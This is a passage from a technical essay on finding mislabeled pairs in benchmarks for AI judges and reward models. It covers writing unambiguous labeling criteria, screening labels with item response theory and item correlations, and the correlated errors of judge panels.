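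Finally, the unaltered answer may contain errors that nobody planted. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, GPT-4o wrote the answers intended as better without special instructions, and was told to include subtle mistakes in the others. Two AI judges then had to agree on which answers were accurate. One user asked for a comparison of pocket computers from 1985 and 1988. The unaltered answer gives the wrong processor and display for the 1985 device. An answer written with instructions to include mistakes gets both right but doesn't make the comparison. Land and Bikel find neither answer satisfactory.

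*RankJudge* (2026) describes a generator of test conversations and addresses these problems in its annotation rules. An annotator approves a pair only if the planned flaw is present and is the only one that matters.

### Reused answers with contradictory labels

A label can look reasonable on its own and still conflict with another label in the same set. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports such conflicts in its own benchmark, which tests whether judges change their verdicts when the instruction is reworded. The benchmark's preference pairs come from MT-Bench's human votes, and the same answer can appear in several pairs.

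Reusing an answer across items is harmless in itself, since voters can prefer answer A to B and answer C to A without contradiction. But if one item records A as better than B and another records B as better than A, no consistent judge can match both. In an earlier version of the benchmark, contradictions over shared answers were so common that a judge reasoning correctly and consistently would have been marked wrong on nearly half of the preference items.

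The labels had passed all of the researchers' existing checks. The researchers found this defect and two others by asking what a rule with no understanding of the answers would score, and whether anything in the files predicted the gold labels. They then removed 67 comparisons and added an automatic check for contradictions. This check needs no expert because it can detect that two labels conflict without determining which one is wrong.

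Removing contradictions still requires choosing which item in each conflict to keep. When Bellibatlu and colleagues gave priority to the items with the firmest majorities, they kept 106 items, 90.6% of them with unanimous votes. Giving priority to the most contested items left 130, 75.4% of them unanimous. They chose the second set because the first was so easy that it could not separate good judges from mediocre ones. The second set therefore contains more pairs on which voters disagreed, and some of those may be ambiguous.

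### Checks for each source of labels

| Source of the label | Typical defect | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key from an older set | The key is wrong or depends on an unnamed source | Solve the question again and compare the key with the original source |
| Answer key after someone adds options | An added option is also defensible | Have an expert assess every added option, including those that no model found suspicious |
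| Program that reads the final answer | Both answers are right and differ only in format | Compare the two final answers by hand |
| Software tests | The tests miss a bug or fail code over a missing library | Run both programs on inputs where their results differ, and read the error messages |
| Older judge's scores | A longer answer wins despite a false statement | Check the facts in both answers without seeing the scores |
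| Models' overall rankings | The higher-ranked model ignored the prompt | Compare both answers with the prompt without knowing which model wrote them |
| Instruction that produced the answer | The "wrong" answer also fits the original prompt | Judge both answers against the original prompt alone |
| Rule that refusals win | The request was harmless | Decide whether the request is harmful before reading the answers |
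| Planted error | The error is missing or trivial, or the other answer has errors too | Confirm that the planted error is present and is the only important flaw |
| Human votes on reused answers | Two labels contradict each other | Search for pairs that share an answer and compare their labels |

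## Writing a criterion that leaves one right answer

Most of those checks require someone to decide whether an answer is acceptable or whether a flaw is important. Two careful people can easily disagree if nobody has defined "acceptable" and "important" for them, so the criterion has to be written before the labels.

### The procedure

Suppose a test set contains two summaries of an apartment lease, written for the tenant. One is complete but gives the notice period for moving out as 30 days, when the lease requires 60. The other is accurate but omits the deposit. The instruction "Choose the better summary" leaves the verdict to the labeler's taste. Five steps turn it into a rule that strangers could apply the same way.

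1. Name the property that decides the pair. Here it is accuracy, meaning that every statement in the summary matches the lease.
2. Rank it against competing properties. Accuracy comes first, then coverage of five listed terms (rent, deposit, length of lease, notice and repairs), then a limit of 100 words. The summary with the wrong notice period therefore loses, although it covers more.
3. State what evidence settles the matter. The labeler compares each statement with the lease and notes the clause that supports or contradicts it. General knowledge of rental law doesn't count.
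4. Write down what would make the pair a tie. Two accurate summaries tie if they cover the same number of terms and both respect the word limit. Two summaries that each contain a false statement also tie, because a tenant should use neither.
5. Try the criterion on people who did not write it. Give them the rule and a few dozen pairs without the intended labels, then look at every pair on which they differ. One reader may accept "about two months" as a match for 60 days and another may not, which the first four steps failed to settle. After a revision, new readers should try new pairs, since the first group has already learned what the author meant.

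The judge's prompt should also include the finished rule. Zeng and colleagues added a few rules to GPT-4's grading prompt, including one that put carrying out the instruction ahead of helpfulness and accuracy. GPT-4's average accuracy on the misleading pairs in LLMBar rose from 73.1% to 80.8%. Some of its apparent failures without the rules may have come from using the wrong criterion.

### Requiring one answer to be objectively better

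LLMBar uses a single criterion, instruction following, which Zeng and colleagues define as correctly understanding an open-ended instruction and meeting its requirements. They required one output in every pair to be objectively better by that standard. If both outputs follow the instruction, the pair does not qualify, even if most people prefer one.

The researchers checked each of the 100 pairs from existing collections for an objective difference. If they found none, or if the label was wrong, they changed the pair, or discarded it if it was difficult to repair. In one discarded pair, the task was to write a yes-or-no question. The outputs were "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?", and the original label marked the first as better. Another discarded pair consisted of two almost identically worded refusals to hack into someone's Facebook account.

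A vague prompt can leave a test pair without a clear winner. One prompt asked for the sentence "The trees were covered with snow" to be "inverted." One output negated the sentence and the other swapped the nouns, so that the snow was covered with trees. Both are possible readings of "invert." The pair had a clear winner only after the researchers rewrote the prompt to ask for a syntactic inversion, which neither output supplied, and replaced the second output with "Covered with snow were the trees."

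They gave the pairs they built themselves the same review. One prompt asked for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The output meant to be better gave 144, so they corrected it to 96.

Some of the labels that survived are still debatable. In one pair, the user writes "Make up a nickname for me." The output labeled better asks for an interesting fact about the user, while the other offers the nickname "Nickname". Zeng and colleagues reason that nobody would accept "Nickname" as a real nickname. But the user asked for a nickname, and only the output labeled worse supplies one. The criterion has no rule for choosing between a poor attempt and a sensible question.

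LLMBar's 94% agreement comes from two of the paper's authors, who had not curated the set and who judged 80 random pairs from it. They chose the same output on 18 of the 20 pairs from existing collections and 57 of the 60 built to mislead. With a sample of 80, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 86% to 97%. Annotators had agreed 66% of the time in AlpacaFarm, one of the collections that supplied pairs. LLMBar's stricter rule probably explains much of the difference, but its raters were also experts who worked on the same project.

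### Putting several properties in order

A single property is often not enough, because answers can be good in several ways. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Does Context Matter?* with answers that must draw on a supplied text, such as a retrieved document or a report to summarize. Developers usually score these answers separately for faithfulness (whether the text supports every claim) and relevance. These scores don't determine a winner when one answer is more faithful and the other more relevant.

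Their benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, has 2,000 pairs and a fixed order of criteria.

1. Refusal. If the text contains the answer, a real answer beats a refusal. If it doesn't, the refusal wins.
2. Faithfulness. Between two real answers, the one with better support in the text wins.
3. Completeness. This counts only if the answers are equally faithful.
4. Conciseness. This counts only if they are also equally complete.

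Each level in the order decides between two answers only when they tie on every earlier level. Xu and colleagues built pairs for each level and tried to keep the two answers equal on the earlier ones. For some completeness pairs, a model removed part of the cited material from a faithful answer and expanded the rest, which kept the length similar. For some conciseness pairs, a model padded an answer with quotations from the source without changing its substance.

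A strict order can be harsh, because a thorough answer with one unsupported date loses to a thin answer with none. Xu and colleagues defend this order on the grounds that invented content is especially damaging in business and other high-risk uses. Someone testing judges of brainstorming notes might reasonably choose another order.

The word "equal" also needs a definition that keeps the labels consistent. Treating two answers as equally faithful when their numbers of unsupported claims differ by at most one can produce inconsistent labels. Suppose answer A has no unsupported claims and covers five points, B has one and covers six, and C has two and covers seven. B beats A and C beats B on completeness, but A beats C on faithfulness, so no ranking of the answers can match all three labels. Sorting answers into fixed classes, such as "no unsupported claims" and "at least one", avoids this.

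Judges may also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o check the explanations of six judge models to see whether each correct verdict was based on the intended criterion. When only verdicts based on that criterion counted as correct, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average. The judges usually had the right reason for verdicts on refusal and faithfulness, but often didn't for verdicts on completeness and conciseness. GPT-4o can misjudge the explanations, so the size of the drop is approximate.

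Telling judges only the criterion that applied to each pair helped a little, mostly with conciseness and with refusals to answer unanswerable questions. Confusion about the order of the criteria therefore explains only a small part of the low scores. The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o1, picked the right answer in both presentation orders on 55.3% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

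### Accuracy or usefulness in RM-Bench

A dispute about RM-Bench's chat pairs centers on the ranking step. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, wanted reward models to reject factually wrong answers regardless of style. After planting the errors, they had GPT-4o rewrite the correct and the flawed answer to each of the 129 chat prompts, first removing the formatting and then summarizing the unformatted text.

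| Style | Average length of correct answers | Average length of flawed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 40 tokens | 40 tokens |
| Detailed, plain text | 351 tokens | 406 tokens |
| Detailed, formatted | 423 tokens | 489 tokens |

For each prompt, Liu and colleagues call three of the nine pairs hard because the flawed answer has the more elaborate style. In two of those three, the correct answer is the short summary.

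This works well when a sentence is enough to answer the prompt. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, the correct short answer says the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the flawed ones say it illustrates entanglement. A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 points, the flawed answer of the same length 4.47, and a longer flawed answer 4.66. The error lowered the score by only 0.01, while the extra words raised it by 0.19. Across all subjects, the reward model with the best overall score was right on 89.0% of easy pairs, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and 46.6% of hard ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to style bias.

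Land and Bikel argue instead that many of the labels are wrong. Their statistical method marked 32% of the hard chat pairs as suspicious, compared with 15% of the easy pairs and 13% of the pairs with matching styles. All three groups are meant to contain the same planted errors, so the higher rate probably comes from comparing short answers with long ones. Land and Bikel also read 27 items, from several benchmarks, on which every general-purpose model had contradicted the label. Fifteen were hard chat pairs from RM-Bench. They judged all 15 to be mislabeled, 14 of them because the answer labeled better was too brief.

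One of these prompts is a request for a Java solution that checks whether a number is a power of three, with a follow-up about doing it without loops or recursion. The largest power of three that fits in Java's standard integer type is 3¹⁹ = 1,162,261,467. Since 3 is prime, the only positive numbers that divide 3¹⁹ are powers of three, so the code can check a positive number with a single division, by testing whether it divides 3¹⁹ evenly.

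The answer labeled better describes the trick in one sentence and contains no code. The other provides a complete, correct program, but its explanation gives the wrong exponent for the constant, calling it 3²⁰. If accuracy ranks first, the short answer wins because it has no error. The program wins if usefulness ranks first, since the user asked for Java and the mistake doesn't affect the code.

The models in Land and Bikel's study were given a different ranking. For harmless requests, the grading prompt listed instruction following first, then helpfulness, then accuracy, so a model that preferred the Java program was following the grading prompt. The label is correct under RM-Bench's rule and wrong under the rule in that prompt. For a judge that received neither rule, the pair is ambiguous.

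Land and Bikel called some labels that involve such a trade-off subjective rather than wrong. In one example, a RewardBench 2 prompt asks for ten flashcards on genetics and related subjects. The answer labeled better has better facts but ignores the flashcard format, while the other follows the format but misdescribes two standard tools, BLAST and GenBank. Another example is the pair about opor ayam, in which an authentic recipe has the wrong name for the type of dish. These pairs may differ from the labeling errors in degree, since a sentence with no code fails a request for code almost completely. But without a written rule, another reviewer could classify the same pairs differently.

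Liu and colleagues defended the hard pairs by comparing four reward models and the chat models trained with them. Reward models that were more accurate on the hard chat pairs tended to produce chat models whose scores depended less on style. This is useful evidence about the hard pairs as a group, but four models is a small sample, and the result can't show that any individual label is correct.

It also lets a judge score well by preferring short answers. A model called SOLAR averaged 69.4% on hard pairs and only 57.5% on easy ones across all subjects. A preference for plain, brief answers would produce that pattern. SOLAR also had the highest chat score of the 20 models in the main ranking.

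RM-Bench's criterion is flawed because it treats length purely as style. A summary of a thought experiment can still answer the question, but if the prompt asks for a program, a summary of one doesn't meet the request. A better rule would first require an answer to do what the prompt asks, then choose the most accurate of the answers that do.

| Rule | Schrödinger's cat: short correct answer or long flawed one | Power of three: short description or program |
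|---|---|---|
| Any factual error loses | Short answer | Short description |
| Usefulness decides, and accuracy breaks ties | Arguable | Program |
| The answer must do the task, then accuracy decides | Short answer | Program |

The third rule keeps the sound label and reverses the doubtful one. It takes more work, because someone has to define what counts as doing the task for each kind of prompt.

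### Human agreement as a release test

The last step of the procedure can also serve as a condition for releasing a test set. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, recommends this after a pilot study in astronomy produced unreliable labels. The study tested research questions generated from papers published before a cutoff date. Raters read abstracts of later papers and decided whether later research had answered each question, partly addressed it, posed it without resolving it, or not addressed it. They separately labeled what became of the question's underlying premise. These labels apply to single questions rather than pairs, but they need clear criteria for the same reason.

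Two human raters, a non-expert and a professional annotation team, labeled 90 questions. They gave the same label 41% to 44% of the time, depending on which of the two labels is counted. Some matches happen by chance, so Mao reports Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the observed share of matching labels and c is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The two raters reached 0.17 on both labels. LLMBar's 94% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.88, if chance agreement there is 50%.

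Agreement between five AI judges and the professional team on the fate of the questions ranged from 0.17 to 0.26, but two of the newest judges, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with each other at 0.60. A developer who checked only whether models agreed would have trusted the labels far too much. Mao concludes that the labels need redesigning, with fewer categories and with conditions that a rater can check. Developers should then measure how well humans agree on the new labels before scoring a judge against them.

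The names of the labels also mattered. When Mao replaced them with neutral codes and kept the definitions word for word, one judge's agreement with its own earlier verdicts fell to 0.57. Rerunning the original prompt gave at least 0.91, and rewording it without changing the meaning gave 0.68. The judge apparently relied on what a word like "answered" suggests as well as its definition. The words "better" and "helpful" could cause the same problem in a criterion for pairs.

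Low agreement doesn't prove that a criterion is bad, because the raters may lack the necessary expertise. Mao's study had only one professional team, and the non-expert was the first author of a system under evaluation, though blinded to which system had produced each question. Two teams of astronomers might have agreed much more often. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, includes a question only if two independent experts answered it correctly. Disagreement among laypeople about those answers would be weak evidence that the questions are flawed.

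High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right either. If two raters each choose the right answer with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

LLMBar's 94% agreement rate fits raters who are right about 97% of the time. It fits raters who are right 3% of the time equally well, because two people who make the same wrong choice also agree. Such low accuracy is implausible for the LLMBar raters, but shared errors on particular pairs are quite likely. For example, two people who both wrongly average speeds of 30 and 60 miles an hour will agree on 45.

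Despite its good overall figure, LLMBar contains a mislabeled pair about 3D printing. Land and Bikel flagged 4.0% to 6.7% of the pairs in the LLMBar subsets they examined, compared with 17.8% of the MT-Bench pairs in the same section of RewardBench. This fits the idea that an objective rule reduces bad labels without eliminating them, though flagged pairs are not confirmed errors and the MT-Bench labels came from GPT-4's scores.

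A test set isn't ready for release if qualified people can't apply its criterion consistently. Even when they can, someone still has to check the labels against the evidence named in the third step.

### What strict criteria leave out

A strict criterion is much easier to write for a math answer than for a condolence letter. A test set that includes only pairs with one defensible verdict will therefore lean towards checkable tasks, although people also use judges to compare essays, advice and tone. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that LLMBar leaves out longer conversations and important qualities such as factual correctness and harmlessness.

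The case for accepting this drawback is that accuracy has no clear meaning when a pair lacks a right answer. Strict pairs may also separate judges better. Zeng and colleagues found that judges with different models and prompts scored about the same on three older test sets but very differently on LLMBar's misleading pairs. Some of that gap comes from their use of ChatGPT to select those pairs. But weaker models also trailed GPT-4 on the 100 pairs that weren't selected this way.

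There is weak evidence that strict pairs remain relevant to practice. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between reward models' results on RM-Bench and the performance of the models trained with them, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, but neither correlation was statistically significant.

One objection to a strict test set is that it would not reveal when a judge is excellent at finding a wrong exponent but poor at choosing the kinder of two letters. Discarding unclear pairs may also make judges look more reliable than they are in everyday use, where such pairs are common. And the need for a checkable rule tempts people to choose a property because it is easy to check, such as a word limit, even though a cruel letter can meet it.

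Leaving out open-ended tasks is worthwhile for a test that reports accuracy, provided that nobody presents the score as a measure of judgment in general. Some of these tasks can be included if the prompt is more specific, for example if it asks for a one-sentence explanation of inflation. This doesn't work for the condolence letter, because any rule precise enough to settle the verdict would probably miss what makes one letter kinder. Such pairs need a test that accepts more than one verdict.

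## Using models' answers to find suspect pairs

Clear criteria help with new test sets, but the existing sets are too large to recheck by hand. At five minutes a pair, rechecking RM-Bench alone would take about 1,000 hours. Screening reduces that work by using models' answers to pick out the pairs people should review.

### Counting the strong judges that reject a label

The simplest screen runs several strong judges on every pair and ranks the pairs by how many judges reject the gold label. A rejection is worth more from an accurate judge. By the earlier formula for label errors among failures, each rejection by a judge with true accuracy a multiplies the odds that the label is wrong by

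a / (1 − a).

Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong, or odds of 3 to 97. If a judge with 95% accuracy rejects a label, the odds that the label is wrong are multiplied by 19, which raises the probability to 37%. If a judge with 60% accuracy rejects it, the odds are multiplied by only 1.5, which raises the probability to 4.4%. More than seven of these weaker judges, making their mistakes independently, would have to reject the label to provide as much evidence as the one strong judge. On a pair with a trap like the average speed, a weak judge may be right less than half the time, in which case its rejection is evidence that the label is correct.

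Counting all models equally ignores differences in their ability. Land and Bikel ranked benchmark items by how many of their 114 models rejected the label, and 73.5% of the top 200 were mislabeled according to the study's reference labels. The share rose to 80.5% when they gave more able models more weight, and to 91.5% when they counted only the ten most able models.

Counting how many models disagree with the key can work much less well in a specialist field. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. The audit flagged 1,140 of 48,662 questions because at least half of the models with a readable answer chose the same answer, and that answer differed from the key. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of the flagged questions against official vulnerability databases, standards and similar sources. It found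 the key wrong in 238 cases (23.8%) and correct in 653 (65.4%), and rated most of the rest uncertain. Two people reviewed 50 of these verdicts and upheld 46.

One of the real errors was in a question about the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The correct answer is 52 bytes, but the answer key lists 60.

The high rate of false alarms probably has several causes. Three of the ten models had only 8 billion parameters, so a majority could include several weak judges. Many questions also depend on conventions for scoring software flaws, which models can easily misapply. And one benchmark's prompt led models to name only one option on 10% to 33% of the questions with several correct options, so they could give the same wrong answer even though the key was right.

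### Fitting a curve to each item

A count records how many models reject a label. The method that Land and Bikel published in May 2026 also uses the pattern of which ones do. It comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists use to analyze exams. The probability that a model matches the gold label on an item is

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

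The letter a no longer stands for accuracy here. The five quantities are:

- Ability, θ, belongs to the model and is the same for every item.
- Difficulty, b, is the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends.
- Discrimination, a, is how sharply the curve changes around that point.
- The floor, c, is the chance that a very weak model matches the label. Guessing gives 50% on a pair, but the floor can be lower if a wrong answer is attractive.
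- The ceiling, d, is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the label.

For a sound pair with a floor of 50% and a ceiling of 100%, a model whose ability equals the pair's difficulty has a 75% chance of matching the label. A ceiling far below 100% means even the strongest models often fail to match the label.

The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect the answers. Land and Bikel used 20,986 items from RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and three sets of multiple-choice questions in science and math. The 114 models date from 2023 to 2026 and include six reward models. The researchers left out models that were near-duplicates of others in their pattern of right and wrong answers.
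2. Remove items that carry no information about ability. On 137 items the most common answer was invalid or tied with another, and on 1,685 every general-purpose model gave the same answer. In most of those 1,685 cases they all agreed with the label. The 27 items on which they all rejected it need separate reading. This leaves 19,164 items.
3. Estimate each model's ability from well-behaved items. Land and Bikel kept the 16,300 items on which success went along with success on the rest of the same subset (a correlation above 0.2). They fixed the ceiling at 1 and the floor at the rate expected from guessing.
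4. Hold the abilities fixed and fit every item twice, once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0. The floor, difficulty and discrimination can vary in both fits.
5. Compare the fits by subtracting one log-likelihood from the other. A log-likelihood measures how probable the observed answers are under a curve, and ℓ is its average per model:

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1).

The curve rises towards certain agreement with the label when the ceiling is 1, and falls from c towards certain rejection when the ceiling is 0. The method flags an item when Δℓ is positive, which means the falling curve fits better.

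Keeping the third step separate matters because models that make the labeler's mistake get credit on a mislabeled item. If such items were used to estimate the models' abilities, they would be harder to detect. The correlation filter removed 97% of the items that later fit the falling curve better.

Fitting one curve per item and flagging the items with low ceilings gives a poor ranking, though it would be simpler. The fitted ceiling was above 0.999 for 12,357 items, so it is almost useless for sorting them. The fitting program can also return the wrong curve. For one mislabeled item in RewardBench 2, it returned a ceiling of 0.73, although stronger models were clearly less likely to match the label.

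### A hard pair and a mislabeled pair

Suppose 100 judges, in five groups of 20, compare the answers in two invented pairs. The table shows how many judges in each group match the gold label.

| Group of 20 judges | Hard pair | Mislabeled pair |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 6 | 13 |
| Below average | 5 | 11 |
| Average | 6 | 9 |
| Above average | 9 | 6 |
| Strongest | 16 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 42 |

Both pairs have 58 rejections, so counting rejections across all judges ranks them equally. But the hard pair has a trap that misleads most judges except the strongest, while the strongest judges reject the label on the mislabeled pair.

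A falling curve fits the numbers for the mislabeled pair closely, while the closest fit from a rising curve is a flat line at 42%. If the abilities of the five groups are evenly spaced, Δℓ is about +0.068, which over 100 judges makes the observed answers about 900 times as likely under the falling curve as under the flat line. For the hard pair, the closest fit from a falling curve is a flat line, and Δℓ is about −0.085.

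Weak judges' votes provide little evidence about the label, but they supply the low end of the curve, which is needed to tell whether the curve rises or falls.

Ambiguous pairs are harder to detect. If judges of every ability split evenly between two equally good answers, both fits are the same flat line, so the score is near zero. The method flags an ambiguous pair mainly when the stronger judges share a preference that contradicts the label.

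### How well the ranking works

To check the ranking, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 judge each label, because people could not review about 20,000 items. For each item, they gave GPT-5.4 up to three justifications from strong models that agreed with the label and up to three from strong models that chose the main alternative. They instructed it to weigh the two sides' reasoning and set aside its own preferences. Its possible verdicts were correct, wrong, subjective and unsure.

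By this standard, 95.0% of the 200 items with the highest Δℓ were mislabeled, compared with 91.5% of the top 200 by the count among the ten most able models, a difference of seven items. The advantage was also small further down the list. The method flagged 874 items, of which 81.0% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 78.6% of the top 874 by the simple count.

The number of models matters more. The next table shows the share of mislabeled items in the top 100 when Land and Bikel removed models from the panel but kept its range of abilities.

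| Models in the panel | Count among the ten most able | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 89% | 98% |
| 57 | 88% | 97% |
| 29 | 86% | 90% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 75% (all seven) | 71% |

The two screens perform about equally well with 15 models, and the simple count does better with seven. The comparison slightly favors the count, though, because the count's ranking of the models came from the full panel of 114.

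Precision measures what share of flagged items are bad, but not how many bad items the screen misses. GPT-5.4 classified about 3% of the more than 18,000 unflagged items as mislabeled or subjective. That is roughly 550 bad items, compared with about 710 among the flagged ones. If these verdicts are right, the method found only a little over half of the bad items.

The reference labels are the weakest part of the study. GPT-5.4, itself a strong model, judged whether other strong models were right to reject a label, so a mistake common to strong models could count as a confirmed label error. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models on the panel. Removing it left the ranking almost unchanged, but the remaining models could still share its mistakes.

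Land and Bikel read every item with a score above 0.05, except those from GPQA. They found that GPT-5.4 detected many bad labels but sometimes accepted one when "subjective" would have been more accurate. It accepted the label on the palindrome item from RewardBench 2, apparently because the justifications it read contained wrong counts of the palindromes.

### Flagged shares by subset

| Subset | Items fitted | Items flagged | Share |
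|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard chat | 349 | 112 | 32% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 112 | 23 | 21% |
| RM-Bench, easy chat | 292 | 43 | 15% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 97 | 14 | 14% |
| RewardBench, ordinary chat | 196 | 26 | 13% |
| RewardBench 2, factual accuracy | 380 | 37 | 10% |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 66 | 3 | 5% |
| RM-Bench, easy math | 1,276 | 23 | 2% |
| RewardBench, math and code | 1,120 | 4 | under 1% |

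These are shares of suspect pairs and shouldn't be quoted as rates of label errors. GPT-5.4 judged the label sound for about a fifth of all flagged items, and many flagged items in RM-Bench's hard chat section are disputes over whether a short accurate answer should beat a full one with a small mistake. The shares also leave out items on which all the general-purpose models agreed. Including them lowers the share for RM-Bench's easy chat section from 15% to 11%. In JudgeBench's knowledge section, a single pair changes the share by a percentage point.

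The shares are still useful for comparing subsets. They are mostly low for sets with a checkable final answer, and high for sets that rely on planted errors or format rules. JudgeBench's knowledge pairs have a high share despite their checkable answers, which is consistent with their answer keys having been inherited and altered.

### Questions on which strong models agree and may be wrong

The method assumes that a more capable model is more likely to match a correct label. GPQA Diamond is a hard test because experts wrote its incorrect options to look plausible to people outside the field. Land and Bikel assumed that all of its labels were correct, but the method flagged six of the 165 questions. Only one of the six ranked in the top 200.

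On these questions the weaker models answered almost at random and the stronger ones converged on the same option. For example, one question asks which of four molecules has a certain kind of symmetry. The keyed answer is a large compound of fused rings, but most of the models that disagreed chose triisopropyl borate. A table of their answers would look just like the one for the mislabeled pair, so the answers alone can't separate the two cases. Land and Bikel call the result "a review queue and not a relabeling".

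Six false alarms in 165 is a low rate, but it matters when wrong labels are rare. Suppose a set of 1,000 equally difficult pairs has 30 wrong labels. At the same rate, the method would flag about 35 of the 970 sound pairs. Even if it caught all 30 wrong labels, fewer than half of the flagged pairs would be mislabeled.

Some of the six may not be false alarms. In a post on an NYU research site, one of GPQA's creators explains that some questions entered the Diamond set with only one expert's correct answer, if the other expert had made a clear mistake. An expert can also agree with the question writer for the wrong reason. The same creator estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions have an objectively correct answer, and guesses that the share is near the top of that range.

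The wording of the two highest-scoring questions also leaves room for doubt. One asks which of four pitfalls are the most common sources of hard-to-spot errors in genomics. The answer key lists two of them, and the strong models that disagreed chose an option that adds a third. The other asks what a researcher must do before modeling how a new molecule binds to its target. Both questions depend on professional judgment, so another specialist might reasonably defend the models' choice.

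### Correlations between items

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use a simpler signal, the correlation between items, which needs no curve for each item. Benchmarks usually summarize a model by its average score, which makes sense if a single ability explains success on all the items. If so, a more able model has a higher chance of success on every item, and no two items should be negatively correlated across models. A negative correlation is a sign that an item is flawed.

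They calculate three versions of this signal:

- The item-total correlation compares success on one item with the model's total score.
- The average tetrachoric correlation compares the item with each of the others. It estimates how strongly the skills behind two items are related when the data record only right and wrong answers.
- The scalability coefficient adds up the item's covariances with all the others and compares the sum with what chance would produce.

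On GSM8K, a set of school math problems in which earlier reviewers had found 88 bad questions out of 997, each signal missed some of the bad questions, and the three signals flagged different ones. The researchers then used the tetrachoric correlation to choose 50 questions from each of nine benchmarks for review. The reviewers included a native Thai speaker for a Thai exam and two licensed medical professionals for the medical questions. On the benchmark with the highest rate, 84% of the 50 questions had a real flaw. The reviewers also found 16 bad GSM8K questions that the earlier review had missed.

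The 84% is the highest of nine results, whereas Land and Bikel's 95% covers all their benchmarks together, so the two numbers don't show which method is better. Truong and colleagues also count grading faults, such as a program that accepts "$7" and rejects "$7.00". An advantage of their result is that people made the final decisions. Land and Bikel's data allow a fairer comparison, because Land and Bikel also ranked the items by a version of the item-total correlation. The correlation and the fitted curve both reached 98% in the top 100, but in the top 200 the correlation reached 88% and the fitted curve 95%.

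A negative correlation can also mean that an item tests a different skill. Truong and colleagues show that this can happen if the strengths that help with one item don't help with another. If many of the models are excellent at algebra but poor at deciding when a refusal is appropriate, a good safety pair could look suspicious in a set made up mostly of math. Screening each subject separately reduces the problem but leaves fewer items for estimating ability.

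The researchers also tried having a model do the first review. OpenAI's o1 examined 100 GSM8K questions, and human reviewers agreed with 98% of its "invalid" labels. But about 30 of the 100 questions were bad, and all but two had grading faults. The test therefore provides very little evidence about how well a model can recognize wrong keys or ambiguous questions.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

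All these screens treat models as separate witnesses, and their errors are often related. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* converts the average correlation between errors, ρ, into an effective number of judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The study's nine judges have a correlation of ρ = 0.391, which gives the effective number of 2.18 mentioned earlier. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Five judges gave 90% of the effective number for all nine. Picking one judge from each model family lowered the effective number to 1.93.

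In the main task of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine AI judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items also had labels from 100 people. All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items, and that verdict differed from the human majority in 9.1% of those cases. If the judges' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

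A unanimous rejection of a gold label is weaker evidence for the same reason. Suppose nine judges, each 90% accurate, all reject a label in a set where 3% of labels are wrong. If their errors were independent, the label would almost certainly be wrong. But on pairs from RewardBench, the study's judges amounted to only 1.99 independent ones. Replacing nine with 1.99 in the calculation, again a rough approximation, gives a 71% chance that the label is wrong.

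The strongest judges seem to make the most correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. They were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three amounted to 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer.

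However, wrong labels can produce this pattern even when judges share no mistakes. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and three judges, each with a true accuracy of 96.7%, make their mistakes independently. Each would score 92%. All three would be marked wrong on nearly all the mislabeled pairs, and the correlation between their recorded errors would be 0.56, the same as in the study. A high correlation between accurate judges' recorded errors may therefore be a sign of bad labels.

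The researchers tested the effect of label errors by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, which raised the average correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But the ten open-weight judges in this test had an average accuracy of about 63%, and they make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels hardly affect the result.

The nine-judge study offers better evidence that shared mistakes are real. Bad labels are less likely on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, yet even there the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. But ambiguity also played a part. All nine judges missed the majority label on 51 items, and on 22 of those, no label was chosen by even half the people.

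Using a different kind of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with JEV, which returns only probabilities. The language models repeated nearly all of JEV's confident errors. The study measured errors against human raters' judgments and could not determine how much shared training, unstated conventions or disagreement among the raters contributed to the repeated errors.

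Weaker judges add some independence. When *Agreement Overstates Evidence* combined six leading models with five small open-weight ones, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. Weak judges are therefore better suited to the low end of a fitted curve than to an equal vote.

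### Choosing a screen

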